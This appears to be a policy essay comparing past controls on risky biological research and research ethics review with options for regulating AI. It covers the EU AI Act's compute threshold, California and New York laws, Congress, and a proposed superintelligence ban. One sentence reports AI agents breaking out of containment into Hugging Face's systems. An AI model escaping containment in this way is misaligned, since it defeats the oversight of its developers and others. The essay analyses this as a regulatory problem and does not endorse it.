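In 2012 two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human respiratory disease. Experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait are called gain-of-function research. Supporters said the results showed which mutations to watch for in nature. Opponents feared an accident or a terrorist following the published method. Alarm grew in 2014, when staff at one government laboratory mistakenly sent out live anthrax bacteria and researchers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox.

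That autumn the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that the NIH found such experiments in 21 projects. A federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, then studied the problem and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function work needed extra oversight. It asked the government to consider ways to oversee that subset regardless of who funded it.

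The review process that followed in 2017 covered only research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services. A funding agency had to refer any proposal that it "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A group of specialists from across the department then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which could reject the advice. The department never defined "reasonably anticipated". As the GAO auditors pointed out, agencies could therefore read the phrase differently, and the department could not be sure it was reviewing every project it should.

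*Research Reviews*, from the department's preparedness agency (ASPR), describes the four projects the group examined in about seven years. Two were influenza projects that had lost funding for their riskier experiments in the 2014 pause. The group reviewed them in 2018 and approved them with changes, and they received the funding in 2019. In the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, the group found the work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed, and the NIH did not fund it.

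According to the GAO auditors, the group in the 2019 case would have accepted the project with extra safeguards, and the NIH funded it after the researchers switched to safer methods. This differs from the other account, but in both the project went ahead without its most dangerous part. Four cases are too few to show whether the process worked. Dangerous proposals may have been rare, or agencies may have failed to refer them, and it is hard to tell which because the trigger for referral was undefined.

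An executive order in May 2025 replaced this approach with a broader one. It called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready, and the NIH suspended its projects in June. The new restrictions were due within a few months, but Reason (2025) found in September that the deadlines had passed without them.

The White House released the new rules in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026). Federal agencies may no longer fund research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or one that resists treatment, if serious harm to society could result. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the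 new ones are based on the possible consequences of the research.

A single independent body reviews proposals that might produce one of these outcomes. It advises the funding agency within ninety days where practicable, or within thirty in urgent cases. Researchers classify their own proposals first, and each year the body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. A researcher or institution that makes a false declaration can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

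NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until agencies had written their guidance and the review body existed. The body was due in October. By early December, ASPR had posted no reviews from it and was still promising details of how it would run. Some researchers had probably been waiting about eighteen months by then.

Experts don't agree on whether the delay matters. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. GAO auditors interviewed eight specialists for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said the research could be dangerous, but four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments and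 four disagreed. A review body drawn from one side of that split could reach very different decisions from one drawn from the other.

Congress has considered a stronger version of the review. The Risky Research Review Act would let an independent board decide whether a federal agency could fund a high-risk project. A Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The same committee had backed it 8 to 1 in the previous Congress, but the full Senate never voted on it. Officials conceded in a footnote to the July 2026 policy that stopping this research at every American organisation would require a further statute.

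| | Gene splicing (US) | Embryo research (Britain) | Dangerous pathogens (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the limit | Scientists, then the NIH | Parliament, on a committee's proposal | The executive branch |
| Who reviewed cases | An NIH committee, then mostly local institutions | A licensing authority | A departmental group from 2017; an independent body under the 2026 policy |
| How fast the rule changed | First major revision after two and a half years | Same fourteen-day limit since 1990 | Pause in 2014, review in 2017, new suspension in 2025, funding ban in 2026 |
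| What stopped | Certain experiments during the pause, and a few types for longer | All research on embryos past fourteen days | Experiments in 21 projects in 2014; the riskiest work in two later proposals; a whole category of federal funding in 2026 |
| Private laboratories | Exempt from the NIH rules, but not from some local ones | Covered | Largely outside the funding rules |

### What carries over to AI

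The main penalty in both American cases was the loss of public money, which is a serious threat to a university. The NIH could even use this threat to regulate research it does not fund. Under a draft biosafety policy that NIH (2026) published in August, an institution with any NIH funding would have to apply the rules to all of its work with biohazards. The same threat would influence academic AI research, but companies fund the largest models themselves and could continue without federal grants. Britain's licensing system would transfer better to AI because criminal law enforces it.

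The comparison with biology is closer on the number of laboratories. Few organisations can train a frontier model, just as few groups could splice genes in 1974, so a regulator would know which ones to contact. But the biologists who paused in 1974 mostly worked at universities, and by waiting they lost some months and perhaps a discovery. An AI company that pauses may lose customers and investors to a competitor.

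Biology is easier to police than AI because it depends on physical materials. A scientist who wants to enhance a virus needs a sample and somewhere safe to keep it, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspection. A trained model is a set of files, and every copy works as well as the original. The nearest equivalent to a registered laboratory is the data centre, which inspectors can examine while a company is training or running a model. But inspecting the data centre can't retrieve the files once the company has published them.

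AI is also harder to contain. The 1976 guidelines could require researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. AI agents can break out on their own, as OpenAI's did when they got into Hugging Face's systems. A laboratory could test a less capable model, but that would reveal less about the model the laboratory meant to release.

Biology is also losing some of the advantage of being physical work, which is easier to regulate. Under the July 2026 policy, purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, remains eligible for federal money unless a foreign country or institution of concern takes part. The policy's strictest controls begin when someone proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House has promised only to convene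 a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

The gene-splicing committee could relax its rules because the experiments stayed much the same while scientists learned more about them. A result from 1977 still applied to the same strain of bacteria in 1979. Evidence about an AI model goes out of date much sooner, because its successor may be able to do things it could not. A finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was safe, for example, would have been a poor reason to exempt Astra. An AI panel could still exempt whole categories of work, but it would have to keep checking whether the exemptions were still safe.

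Time is a further difficulty. Two influenza projects waited about five years for a decision and funding. OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra safely less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model. The new pathogen body has ninety days for an ordinary case, which is more than three times as long.

In 2023 Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* proposed a National Science Advisory Board for AI Security, modelled on the biosecurity board and its 25 voting experts. The appeal was that an advisory board would be more flexible than a licensing agency and would delay fewer useful products. The biosecurity board's history shows the weakness of this plan. It raised the question of privately funded research in 2016, and ten years later the government was still asking a working group to explore it. An AI board with the same powers would face that problem immediately,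 since nearly all the models it would need to review would be privately funded.

In 1990, Parliament set a fourteen-day limit on embryo research that no laboratory could yet reach, so nobody had to abandon existing work or withdraw a product. Lawmakers could likewise restrict abilities that no current AI model has, but they would find it harder to say when a model had crossed the line. Anyone can check the embryo limit by counting days, whereas OpenAI needed weeks of expert testing to decide whether Astra was Critical.

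## Writing the limits into law

Warnock's committee could propose a fourteen-day limit on embryo research, but only Parliament could punish a laboratory that ignored it.

### What only a legislature can supply

In most democracies, only a legislature can create a criminal offence, and it usually sets the largest fine a regulator may impose. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses AI in a prohibited way risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer of a general-purpose model, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, which is enough to change a decision about a release.

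A statute is also harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

Legislatures control public money too, and a regulator cannot test a frontier model without money to pay engineers, whatever its legal powers. Legislatures can also compel witnesses to testify. Democrats will gain that power in both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects their plans for using it. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and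 the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic.

Finally, a legislature can choose among competing values and defend the choice as the result of a vote. California's lawmakers defined a catastrophic risk from AI as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A member who thought twenty deaths should qualify could propose an amendment for the others to vote on.

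### How Europe made its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, regulate "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most of the rest alone. This approach suits a product with one purpose, but not a model that can write code, draft letters and answer medical questions, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months after the proposal.

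The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter nearly failed in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on these models and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect their own young AI companies. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the Commission had proposed it. The delay helped in this case, because a law finished in 2022 would have lacked useful rules for the most powerful models.

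The EU AI Act places few restrictions on research. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most testing of a product before it reaches the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties that start during training, but European regulators have no general power to review an experiment and block it.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. By then companies were supposed to have technical standards, which turn a broad legal duty such as "accuracy" into something an engineer can check. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have complied. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August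 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

So legislators postponed the rules. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council approved it by the end of the month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and high-risk systems built into products covered by other EU safety laws have until August 2028. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

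The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that a company that cannot meet them in 2026 may be no more able to in 2027. That is a fair criticism of the Act's substance. But the technical committees were to blame for much of the delay, which shows that delegating to experts does not guarantee speed. Legislators had given the committees this work because they could not do it themselves.

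### Counting operations

Legislators also had to decide which general-purpose models were powerful enough to justify extra duties for their developers, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting. They chose a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion additions or multiplications) to train it.

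Developers can estimate the number of training operations before training starts. Each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, takes part in about six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training process corrects it. The total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

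A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test scores or number of users, and the Act's Scientific Panel can prompt it to do so.

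A compute threshold is AI regulation's closest equivalent to a limit on an embryo's age in days. Both are proxies that anyone with the records can check. But developers keep getting more ability out of each operation, while embryos develop no faster than they did in 1990. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 five months earlier. DeepSeek nonetheless reported that V3 outperformed Llama 3.1.

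Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that pace held for the three years after negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a developer could then match a threshold-sized model of 2023 with about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a twentieth as many. A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

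The threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models above that level by mid-2025. Many were no longer among the most capable. Raising the number would exempt those models from the extra duties, but it would also exempt more efficient and possibly more dangerous ones. Lowering it would cover more of the efficient models but also more of the less capable ones.

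The Act's drafters expected some of this, so they let the Commission change the threshold, or supplement it with other measures, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Parliament and the Council then have three months, extendable by another three, to object. This is much quicker than passing a new statute, and it keeps a legislative veto, but it works only if the Commission notices in time that the threshold is out of date. The power to designate individual models is probably the better safeguard, since it lets officials act on what a model can do.

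### What the American states did

California's legislature first passed a strong bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

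Newsom then asked a group of academic experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Legislators drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which extends the law slightly beyond public deployment.

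New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
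|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a frontier developer | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with high-risk rules postponed | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |

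Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California officials must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can change the threshold. A fine of $1 million is trivial to a company that makes billions. Both laws mainly give outsiders information necessary for a stronger law.

### The record in Congress

Members of Congress have spent much of their effort on AI debating whether states should be allowed to regulate it at all. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, while opponents answered that Congress had no national rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, after another attempt in Congress had failed, Trump signed an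 executive order that created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court but could not itself repeal them.

Congress made little progress on national AI rules in 2026. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would have required outside audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week the House did pass a separate bill that would require state regulators only to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described this bill as "relatively toothless" and as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the November elections. House members then left Washington until after the elections, as McDaniel (2026) reported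 in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

The Senate also made little progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three AI proposals there, none with a timetable for a vote. Talks between the parties on a safety bill had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even introduce one before the election. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

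Senators also disagree about how to organise the work. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee, a special committee devoted to one subject, to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how best to move quickly in the new Congress, and a select committee was one proposal (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Such a committee could give members time to learn the subject and staff who know it. Creating it could also take months, partly because the existing committees have little reason to give up their share of the work.

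### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone furthest towards restricting research itself. In September 2026 they introduced a bill to outlaw artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

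The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A board of experts would advise the department. Congress would forbid one kind of research itself and leave the department to judge the rest.

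Some people who build these systems support the ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar bill in Britain.

The problem is how the bill defines what it prohibits. Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release credits today's models with automating research and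 hacking into computers, both listed traits. By the sponsors' account, leading companies already have systems the bill would ban. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Sanders and Casar could answer that they mean to stop the companies now, before they build something worse. Under their summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a developer could make some existing models legal by altering them. But nobody can reliably remove a trait as general as deception, and an outright ban on possession would hinder researchers who keep dangerous models to study them. A judge would also have to decide what "greatly accelerate" means, with someone's liberty at stake.

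Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, but opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research too broad. Marcus argues that the ban would leave the United States behind and that the drafters are naive about how hard it is to measure a model's abilities. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more powerful systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could control them.

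Aguirre's wording divides the work better. Congress would set the burden of proof, and an authority whose members could understand the evidence would decide whether a developer had met it. If control methods improved, the authority could allow more research without waiting for Congress to repeal a ban. But "high assurance" could mean almost anything until the authority had decided a few cases, so the choice of members would matter a great deal.

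Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. It might attract Republican votes, but it would still need a workable definition of the term. Reason notes that the September bill uses the phrase once and doesn't define it. Companies already use models to write code and run experiments, so legislators would have to specify how much of that work to allow.

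### What legislators know, and who tells them

Congress once had its own experts for questions like these. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, governed by six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The staff convened outside specialists for each subject and wrote some 750 reports, on topics from missile defence to genetic testing. The reports usually set out options and the likely consequences of each, leaving the choice to members. The office cost about $20 million a year.

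A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics said it duplicated other bodies' work, and some thought it leaned towards the Democrats. They also complained that a report could take more than a year and arrive after the vote it was meant to inform. Such delays would be a more serious problem for AI, because several new models can appear in a year.

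No single body replaced it. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. Outside groups also pay for technologists to spend a year or so in congressional offices. The range of AI bills adds to the difficulty, because a member's few technology staff may have to cover all of them. The law firm Steptoe's August list of federal bills (2026) includes one to help copyright owners find out which works developers have used for training and another against fraudulent online advertisements.

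AI companies lobby to influence how these limits are written. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million. Meta spent more than $26 million, though it also lobbies on many other subjects. Even more money goes to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules.

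Lobbyists often have information that legislators need, such as what a proposed test would cost. They are also biased advisers of the kind that Crawford and Sobel modelled. Hearing from rival developers helps when they want different things, as OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes do, but it helps much less when they all share an interest, such as keeping fines low. A legislature without its own analysts can then be captured, meaning that its decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees, even if nobody lies to it.

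### Why legislatures are slow

Ignorance accounts for some of the delay. European lawmakers had to learn about general-purpose models halfway through writing their Act, and the definitions in the superintelligence bill might have been tighter if Congress had more technical staff. But members of Congress studied AI a good deal and still failed to act. The Senate held nine private forums on AI in 2023. A House task force published 89 recommendations in December 2024, and its co-chair Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

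Disagreement explains more of the American record. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that both parties were internally divided. Trump's opposition makes agreement harder still, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the Democratic majorities that arrive in January will be far short of that.

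Legislators can act fairly quickly when they agree about the harm. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. European legislators banned AI "nudifying" tools in the same 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The technology behind such images is no easier to understand than a chatbot, but hardly anyone wanted to defend the product.

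Deliberate caution is harder to identify, because a politician who gives in to lobbying can call it prudence. The best American example is Newsom's veto, which led to expert advice and a new law within a year, although that law left out the demands companies had most disliked. In Congress, caution seems a weak explanation, since members who wanted to wait for better evidence could have passed a law requiring companies to supply it. A revived Office of Technology Assessment could help them write such a law, but it could not settle whether California should be allowed to keep its own.

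## Reviewing research proposals before work begins

Legislators can forbid a kind of research, but someone still has to read each proposal and judge whether the ban covers it. Review boards at American universities have screened experiments on people in this way since the 1970s. Most AI projects never reach these boards, even though the boards seem like the natural place to send them. The boards also rarely consider what a finished model could do to the public.

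### What human-subjects boards leave out

Institutional review boards follow rules written in response to medical scandals. In the best known, the Tuskegee study, American government doctors followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years and withheld treatment. In 1979 a federal commission responded to such abuses with the Belmont Report, which asked researchers to respect the people they study, avoid harming them, and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule turned these principles into procedures.

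Those procedures protect the people who take part in a study. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains that boards usually decline to review projects about algorithms, because the Common Rule covers research about people. Even when a board does review a project, under federal rules it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

Suppose a university team wants to train a model on public code to find flaws in hospital software. The project has no human subjects, so the university's ethics board has nothing to review. If the team then asks twenty programmers to try the model, the board will check that they have consented and that their data is secure, but not whether criminals could use the model against hospitals.

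This narrow remit is sensible because a board that could weigh every distant consequence might block a study of policing or inherited disease if its members disliked the likely findings. The boards are also already slow and inconsistent, so few researchers would want them to take on more. But the narrow remit creates a distinction that Pamuk called morally arbitrary, since the boards protect twenty volunteers but not the hospitals' patients.

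### Stanford's condition on a grant

In 2020 Stanford University set up a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider risks to society. Voluntary checklists and drop-in advice attract mainly people who already care about the subject, so the organisers needed a way to make researchers take part. A Stanford institute that funds AI research across the university agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed the review.

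The applicant submits a statement of a page or more with the grant proposal. It describes the risks to the society where the team expects people to use the research, to vulnerable groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. Early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking for remedies too. Applicants must now state a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce the risk, and show how their own design applies it. For example, a team worried that a medical algorithm might work badly for Black patients could adopt the principle that developers should audit all such algorithms for bias, and then plan to collect the data for an audit.

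The institute first uses scientific merit to choose the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each proposal, including one from the applicant's broad field and one with a different perspective. The panel has included professors of medicine, philosophy, computer science, history and five other subjects. Each reader writes comments and scores the proposal from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The applicant never sees the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.

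Proposals that cause little concern go forward with the comments attached. The rest go back to their authors, who respond to the comments and often promise changes. Because the panel members are judging their own colleagues, the first comments are anonymous and the chairs handle any later rounds. The panel then recommends for or against funding. The institute makes the final decision, but the panel can delay a grant by asking another question.

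One of the larger proposals in the first year came from six professors who wanted to build AI tutors for use online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers and which students the data would represent. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups of students and consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel then passed the proposal.

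The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

That record could mean that coaching works, or that professors dislike refusing their colleagues. The panel's review of a project on sensors that detect stress at work suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. An employer could use such a sensor to spy on staff, but in their first statement the researchers promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the researchers described how they would protect the data but not what should happen once a company was selling the sensor. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, which is a weak safeguard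 because an employer can buy the sensor without reading the papers.

### What the researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects and got replies from 23 projects (66%). Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. All said they would submit to it again, though 37% of those who had not had to revise their statements would do so only if the funder required it.

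The effect looks smaller in the interviews. Only four of the sixteen researchers interviewed could name something specific they had changed. One had made privacy the main question in a project on buildings and well-being. Another six expected to make changes later, because their projects had barely begun.

These samples are small. The published percentages are consistent with 26 survey answers, so the 95% confidence intervals below are wide. The intervals show how far chance could have shifted each figure if the respondents were a random sample of similar researchers.

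| Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Would submit to the review again | 100% | 87% to 100% |
| Thought it made public criticism of their project less likely | 73% | 54% to 86% |
| Said it influenced their design | 58% | 39% to 74% |
| Could name a specific change (interviews) | 25% | 10% to 49% |

The intervals do not account for the twelve projects with no reply. If the review changed none of them, it influenced only about 38% of the 35 projects.

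Self-reports also can't show what the researchers would have done without the review, and nobody recorded their habits beforehand or followed a comparison group. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so the sample probably over-represented supporters, and some may have wanted to please a programme that could fund them again. Most importantly, a changed design may not prevent any harm. A stronger test would be to send a random half of the funded projects to the panel and ask outside experts to compare the final designs without knowing which the panel had seen.

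The panel's written comments are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned. Some of those issues may have been trivial, but the applicants had every reason to look for problems and still missed them.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, representing over $67 million in research funding. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures in a letter urging the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, to ask applicants about potential harms too. Bias was the most common risk, in 80% of projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter does not include how many proposals the panel recommended against, which would help show whether the panel is willing to say no.

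One project described in the letter would probably not have concerned a human-subjects board. The researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and while writing their statement they realised that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel, which began writing its own framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review had found a serious danger early, but the researchers and reviewers had no agreed standard for how much protection was enough.

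### China's ethics committees

Stanford's method works only on people who want a grant. In April 2026 ten Chinese government bodies, including the ministries of industry and of science, issued trial measures that apply to companies as well as universities. Anyone planning AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health or the environment must get approval first, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

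Each organisation must set up its own ethics committee, with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The measures build on general rules for research ethics from 2023. According to a summary of those rules by Mondaq, a legal news site, a committee needs at least seven members. At least five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision, so a decision needs at least four votes. An organisation without a suitable committee can pay a local service centre to do the review.

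Two committee members can review a project by themselves if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if it makes only minor changes to approved work. If either of them objects or has doubts, or if they disagree, the full committee reviews it. Projects on a high-risk list need a second review by outside experts.

Suppose a private company wants to build a system that adjusts hospital ventilators without waiting for a doctor. The project belongs on the high-risk list because the system would be highly autonomous and its mistakes could injure someone. The project leader submits the technical plan, the sources of data, the testing methods, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. If the committee accepts the application for review on 1 March, it has thirty days, until 31 March, to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It can take longer if the case is complex.

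If the committee refuses a project, the project leader has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven working days, so an appeal adds about two weeks.

If the committee approves the project on 31 March, the company applies to the provincial authorities, who appoint a group of experts. The experts check whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules. This review must be finished within thirty days of the authorities receiving the application, so by 30 April if it arrives the same day. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' findings. The measures set no deadline for that decision, but work could begin in early May, about two months after the original application.

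The committee would have to check on the project again by early November, because follow-up reviews of high-risk work should generally be no more than six months apart. For other projects the limit is twelve months. If the company decided in August to use the system on newborns, the risks would change significantly and the project would have to go through both reviews again. This rule works only if the company reports the change or the committee notices it.

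Review is much faster in a public emergency, such as an epidemic, when a committee should normally finish within 72 hours. For high-risk work, it should finish its own part within 36 hours. If the 72-hour limit covers both stages, that leaves another 36 hours for the outside experts.

The high-risk list has only three categories:

- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
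- models and applications that can shape public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The list does not clearly cover a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, as Astra can, or one that could help someone design a pathogen. The ministries could close these gaps quickly because they can add to the list without going back to the legislature. But the current list reflects officials' judgment of which dangers matter, and no elected body had to approve it.

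An exemption could also weaken the second category. A project may not need the outside experts if the state registration required for many public AI services already includes ethical requirements. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes the exemption's aim as reducing paperwork. But registration usually happens when the model is nearly ready for the public. Although the company's own committee would still review the project at the start, outsiders might not examine it until the company had spent its money and wanted to launch.

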